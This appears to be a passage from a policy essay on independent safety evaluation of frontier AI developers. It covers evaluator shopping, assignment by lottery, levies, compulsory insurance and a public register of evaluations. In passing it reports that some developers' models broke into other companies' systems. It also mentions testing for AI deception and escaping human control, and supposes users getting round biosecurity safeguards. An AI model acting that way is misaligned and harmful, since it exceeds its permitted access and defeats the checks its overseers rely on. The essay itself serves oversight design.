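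California's SB 813 would have made audits more valuable to AI developers by shielding them from certain lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has passed a weaker version, a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Certification by an IVO would help a developer in court but would not protect it completely.

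A certificate with legal force is useful to a developer even if nobody believes it, as a AAA rating was to an arranger. If Connecticut approved five IVOs and a developer could apply to all of them without disclosing any refusals, it would need only one lenient or mistaken IVO to get its certificate.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The annual requirement stops a developer from skipping an audit it expects to fail, but the developer can still shop among auditors unless the rules also limit its choice or make it disclose every auditor it has approached.

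In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Some good evaluators might welcome that, since licensing is slow and could favour large audit firms. But lenient evaluators would have less to fear from the government, because it would have no licence to revoke.

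### Whether developers have shopped for evaluators

The concern that AI developers will shop for favorable evaluators is so far based on incentives. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms "that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors", and AI Frontiers argues that independent verification organizations would have a financial reason to be lenient. There appears to be no public case of a developer collecting several assessments and hiding the bad ones, or replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

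The lack of a known case is weak evidence that shopping doesn't happen, because the contracts are confidential and a company can leave an assessment without outsiders noticing. Freedman and Hadfield make a similar point about accidents. The public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems only because the two developers chose to disclose it.

The methods economists used to detect ratings shopping would not work for AI evaluators. Economists compared thousands of securities that agencies had graded on a common scale, then counted how many failed. AI evaluators assess only a few companies, often on different questions and with different access. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If two evaluators disagreed about a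 model, outsiders would struggle to tell leniency from an honest difference in method.

Developers also have less reason to shop than arrangers did. A favourable evaluation may help a developer's reputation, but it doesn't yet open a market or reduce a capital charge. Developers also have few evaluators to choose from. Freedman and Hadfield say that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and leading cybersecurity and audit firms have much of the expertise that independent verification would need. Both conditions could change quickly if legislators attach legal benefits to a certificate and new firms compete to issue it.

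## Designing assigned or user-paid evaluation for AI

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord that calls on the largest AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules.

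The designer of an assigned or user-paid evaluation system for AI has to decide who selects the evaluator, who pays, who grants access, what must be public and who checks the evaluator's work. Experience with credit ratings is relevant to all of these choices, but AI differs from bonds in ways that change some of the answers.

### Who selects the evaluator

Under the Senate's scheme for structured products, a board would have picked the rating agency so that the arranger couldn't. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit.

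Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping" in its Advanced AI Framework. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Anthropic now chooses its own evaluators and would lose that choice under random assignment, but the company presents the idea only as an option. It firmly recommends that the law require large developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator.

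A lottery needs several evaluators to choose from, and there may not be enough. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise. Apollo mainly tests for deception, for example, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. If only three evaluators could assess biological risks, and one employed people who own shares in the developer while another was busy, the lottery would have only one candidate.

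The board could instead draw a lead evaluator at random and let it hire specialists. Brundage and colleagues recommend such subcontracting, with the lead taking responsibility for the whole audit. The developer should have no say in which specialists the lead hires, or it could shop for specialists instead.

Under the Senate's scheme, a rating board would have assigned an agency to each deal. For AI, it makes more sense to assign an evaluator to a developer for a fixed period, such as two years, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer works. METR's staff, for example, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on a single question. A fixed period also stops a developer from reapplying until it draws a lenient evaluator, as issuers could have done under the Senate's scheme.

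The evaluator may become too friendly with the developer over those two years, so the board should then move it to another developer. Rotation alone is not enough. Gujarat's pollution auditors had to change plants after three years, but they still filed false reports while the factories chose and paid them.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may refuse to evaluate the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. They recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. If nobody accepts an assignment, a public body would need its own staff to do the evaluation.

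*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons for having such staff. It compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation and finance. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private firms do more of the rest. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees. The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure which arrangement works best.

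A developer also needs a way to object to an evaluator that has poor security or close ties to a competitor. But if only three evaluators are qualified, two unexplained vetoes would let the developer choose its own evaluator. The developer should have to give the board evidence for its objection, and the board should pick the replacement.

### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want several licensed IVOs to compete for developers' business. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes and IVOs use their own methods to check whether a model meets them. Separate bodies build the model, test it and set the standard.

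The best argument for competition is that nobody yet knows the right way to test these models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Competing verifiers can try different methods, whereas a single official method could build the same mistake into every assessment, as the rating agencies' similar mortgage models did before 2008. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that competition will produce a "race to the top".

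Models of rating shopping predict the opposite when the assessed company chooses its assessor, because each additional assessor gives it another chance of a favourable result. Fathom answers that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable in practice. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, replies in AI Frontiers that a government able to police verifiers would have little need for them. That goes too far, since checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than doing them all. In Gujarat, for example, engineers rechecked only a fifth of the readings.

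Weil's objection is stronger for catastrophic risks, because revoking a licence after a catastrophe is too late to prevent the harm. Fathom itself says that verification of these risks should be compulsory, and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary verification.

Licensed verifiers could still compete if a board decided which of them assessed each developer. They could develop rival methods, and they would try to impress the board rather than the developer.

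### Who pays, and why a ten-percent limit would fail

If developers pay their evaluators directly, a regulator might copy the ten-percent rule that applies to credit rating agencies. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same amount would then need at least 11 clients, because with ten, each would supply exactly 10% of its revenue, which breaks the rule.

That is more than the number of frontier developers, unless "frontier" is defined broadly. In their survey of outside assessment, Brundage and colleagues name six Western developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. A broader count could include the 16 developers that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Even then, an evaluator would have to work for 11 of the 16 to stay within the limit. If its largest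 client paid three times as much as each of the others, the evaluator would need 28 other clients.

Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. Even a 15% limit would require at least seven clients paying equal amounts. An evaluator paid equally by five developers could also comply with the 10% rule if more than half its revenue came from elsewhere, such as grants or work for smaller companies. But a revenue limit doesn't help when all the clients want the same lenient answer.

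### A levy on developers

A levy avoids this problem because the companies that provide the money don't control how it is spent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05% of its AI-related capital spending, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to select and pay the assessors. Five companies paying an average of $30 million would provide $150 million a year.

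Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its computing power may own few data centres and so pay little. Total spending on computing power would be a fairer basis.

The levy should also be compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an opt-in fee, which would be easier to introduce but would leave developers with some power over the budget. If the largest contributor supplied $50 million of the $150 million, it could threaten to withdraw that money after a harsh assessment. The SEC's staff similarly worried that large agencies might decline to join the Senate's rating board.

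A public body could collect the levy and assign the evaluators, but political pressure might replace commercial pressure. The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to leave federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. Public bodies can also be secretive. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the US government's testing framework for AI hides its criteria, its evaluators and the companies taking part. A law could reduce these risks by fixing the levy's formula, giving the body a budget for several years and requiring it to publish its assignments. The law should also set a deadline for starting, because Congress gave the SEC no deadline for assigned credit ratings and the SEC never wrote the rule.

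Brundage and colleagues discuss levies, insurers and pooled funds as alternatives to payment by the developer. They want progress on these by the end of 2026, but don't recommend any one of them because there is little evidence about how well they work.

### Whether customers or governments would pay

Businesses that use AI models have reason to want honest assessments, because a faulty model could leak their data or damage their work. Desai lists what they need to know, including who performed the assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out. One new service combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's data controls, with quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents.

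But customers have the same free-rider problem as investors. If a thousand customers each valued a $2 million assessment at $5,000, together they could easily cover its cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Investor-paid rating agencies deal with this by keeping their ratings from non-subscribers. That would be a poor solution for AI, because a warning about a dangerous model should reach everyone. Demand also seems weak so far. Panellists at the February 2026 workshop described in Fathom's account said industry did not yet want independent assurance strongly enough.

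Customers may also want strictness about the wrong risks. Weil notes that people buying an electrical appliance want it to be safe because they could get hurt, whereas much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on others. A company might pay to learn whether a model makes errors in its accounts, but not whether a stranger could use the model to design a weapon. Some customers might even prefer a lenient assessment if they needed a certificate to satisfy their own regulator, much as US life insurers have reason to like generous private ratings.

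Governments don't have the free-rider problem because they can pay for evaluation out of taxes, and they are responsible for protecting third parties. But a government may want its own AI industry to stay ahead, or may already depend on the model being evaluated. The NAIC's treatment of mortgage securities showed that a public body can pay for an independent estimate and then use it to set a lenient requirement.

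### Making an insurer bear the losses

Weil proposes giving whoever pays for the evaluation a reason to want it to be accurate. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the developer or hire an evaluator to do it. The insurer would have to pay the resulting claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the client to a cheaper competitor if it overestimated the risk. It would also keep monitoring the developer while the policy ran, and could require the developer to fix problems as a condition of cover.

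The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. It could do both without judging whether a model is safe. Unlike some IVO proposals, the scheme would give developers no protection from lawsuits. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole developer. A major change, such as a new training run, would require a new assessment.

Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, a product tester that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know whether electrical equipment would cause fires. US car insurers also fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because insurers pay for those accidents.

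The main objection to letting insurers pay for credit ratings is that a life insurer gains from an inflated rating, because it can hold less capital. This objection does not apply to liability insurers paying for AI safety assessments, because a liability insurer that accepts an inflated assessment pays more in claims. But liability insurers would also gain from inflated assessments if regulators let a favourable assessment reduce the capital they had to hold.

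Pricing the insurance would be hard. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, find no consensus on how to model AI risks. General-purpose AI can fail in too many ways to list, whereas nuclear engineers can identify most of the ways a reactor might fail. Weil replies that insurers don't need an exact probability, only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down.

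Those examples show that insurers will quote a price, but they don't show that the price will be accurate. A developer would probably buy from the insurer with the lowest quote, much as an issuer publishes the best of several ratings. If five insurers independently estimate a developer's expected claims, and each estimate is correct on average with a standard deviation of 40%, the lowest will be about 46% too low on average. An insurer that underestimates common losses will soon find out, but one that underestimates an event with a 0.1% chance each year has a 97% chance of collecting premiums for 30 years without a claim.

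An insurer cannot lose more than it has, so it has too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but an insurer that can pay at most $5 billion has an expected loss of only $5 million a year. Halving the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but $2.5 million to the insurer, so the insurer would not insist on a precaution that cost much more than $2.5 million a year.

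Weil accepts that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He suggests that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do, and courts could award punitive damages after near misses. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, would prevent many catastrophes too.

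The last argument is only partly convincing. Better security probably reduces both kinds of loss, but safeguards against biological weapons may barely reduce everyday claims, so an insurer would have less reason to pay for testing those safeguards. Compulsory insurance therefore suits common harms better than the rare ones that worry governments most.

### Who grants access

The developer still controls the models and records, no matter who selects and pays the evaluator. The SEC could require arrangers to share loan data with agencies they hadn't hired because copying a data file is easy and fairly safe. Sharing an AI model would be riskier, since a copy could help a competitor or a hostile government.

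To reduce the risk of leaks, Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on the developer's premises or its monitored computers, and that only a small part of the team see the most sensitive material. They also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure hardware that protected both the model and the test, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Evaluators also need good security themselves, which may rule out some small organisations.

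An assigned evaluator must also have a remedy if the developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors do. But Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that if evaluators give a bad score for secrecy, the score no longer represents their best estimate of the risk. A project called AI Lab Watch once marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

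An evaluator could avoid this by publishing its best estimate alongside a list of the claims it couldn't verify. A regulator could then decide what to do about the refusal. In one option that Anthropic describes, a government agency could penalise a developer if the evaluator had too little time or access, and even stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem.

Some evaluators need no special access because they test models already on the market. Like subscription rating agencies that rely on public financial statements, they can assess a company that didn't invite them. Developers can block the evaluators' accounts or threaten legal action, so Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting researchers who test models in good faith.

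### What must become public

An evaluator should publish enough of its reasoning for outsiders to test it, as economists tested CDO ratings. Anthropic proposes that evaluators protect confidential information but otherwise be generally free to publish, including criticism of the developer's redactions.

Full publication would be unwise, however, because a detailed biological test could help someone build a weapon, and a developer could train its next model to pass a test it had seen. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a standard summary of the scope, conclusions and level of confidence. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions.

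The cheapest measure is a public register of every evaluation a developer commissions. Each entry could list the evaluator, the subject, the start date, and whether the evaluator finished and published the work. Even if the register contained no results, outsiders who knew an evaluation had taken place would put pressure on the developer to publish it, as in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of rating shopping.

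To work, a register of evaluations would have to include those a developer cancelled and list each one before anyone knew the result. Evaluators should file entries too, so that a missing entry would be easier to notice. Brundage and colleagues propose a related public tracker that would show each company's lead auditor and its recent conclusions.

Developers commission many small exploratory tests, and a register might lead some to commission fewer if every test raised questions. To limit this, the rule could cover only outside bodies that receive non-public access to assess catastrophic risks. Readers of the register should also be slower than bond investors to assume the worst about an unfinished evaluation, because it may only mean that the model changed.

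The register would not stop a developer from hiring an evaluator known to be lenient, or an evaluator from softening its findings to keep a client. But it needs no levy, lottery or new scientific method, and it would provide the first systematic evidence of whether developers shop for favorable evaluations.

### Who checks the evaluator

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. It would need the power to judge evaluators' methods, whereas the SEC is not allowed to regulate the substance of credit ratings.

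A board that scored AI evaluators by outcomes would have even less evidence than one that scored credit raters by defaults. Suppose a catastrophe follows 0.1% of a careful evaluator's approvals and 1% of a careless one's. After ten approvals each, the careful evaluator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. If the board initially thought an evaluator was equally likely to be careful or careless, a clean record would raise the chance that it was careful from 50% to only 52%.

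Anthropic suggests rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. This gives quick results but may reward good writing more than good testing. The checks should depend on whether the evaluator is generating facts or analysing evidence, a useful distinction that Buck draws. A second team can repeat a test of what a model can do, much as Gujarat's engineers remeasured a chimney. A judgement about a developer's overall risk has no correct measurement to compare it with, so the best check is to give another team the same evidence and compare the two teams' reasoning.

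The board could also plant flaws in test models and count how many each evaluator finds. If a careful evaluator finds 80% of them and a careless one finds 50%, a trial with 20 flaws would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the results would arrive in weeks. Credit raters can't be tested this way, because nobody can create a mortgage security with a default rate that is known to the tester but hidden from the rater.

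### One model release under three designs

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and doesn't know that users can get around the safeguards that are meant to stop it from helping with biological weapons. Three licensed evaluators are available. Two are thorough, and each has a 70% chance of finding the weakness. The third charges $3 million less and has a 30% chance.

In the first design, the developer chooses and pays a licensed verifier, and a public register lists every evaluation the developer commissions. A developer that cares most about its reputation may hire a thorough verifier. If it wants a quick approval, it hires the third verifier, which has a 30% chance of finding the weakness. The register then lists only one evaluation and gives no sign of a problem.

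The second design funds evaluations with a levy and assigns each one by lottery to one of the three evaluators with equal probability, so the chance of finding the weakness is 57%. If the board has another of the three repeat a random fifth of assessments, and the evaluators' mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 62%. Once these checks have led the board to drop the third evaluator, the chance is at least 70%.

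In the third design, the developer must have insurance, and the insurer chooses the evaluator. The insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a weakness like this, and that a weakness nobody finds has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Hiring a thorough evaluator reduces the chance of that harm by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.08 percentage points. This reduction is worth $80 million to society, but the insurer counts only the claims it would pay. The insurer gains from spending the extra $3 million only if its cover exceeds $3.75 billion.

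| | Licensed verifiers and a register | Lottery and levy | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The developer | A public board | The insurer |
| Who pays? | The developer | All large developers | The insurer, out of the premium |
| Chance of finding the weakness | 30% or 70%, depending on the developer's choice | 62% at first, later at least 70% | 30% with cover below $3.75 billion, 70% above |
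| Who can delay the release? | A regulator, if the law allows it | A regulator, if the law allows it | The insurer, by refusing cover |
| Main danger | The verifier softens its findings to keep the client | The board gives in to political pressure | The developer finds a more lenient insurer |

Finding the weakness helps only if somebody makes the developer fix it. If the law forbids releasing a model without insurance, an insurer can do this immediately by refusing cover, though the developer might switch to an insurer that hasn't seen the finding. In the first two designs, a regulator must have the power to delay the release and be willing to use it.

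The second and third designs could also be combined. If the board drew the evaluator and the insurer had to accept it, the quality of the assessment would no longer depend on the size of the insurer's cover. The insurer could still refuse to cover the model until the developer had fixed the weakness.
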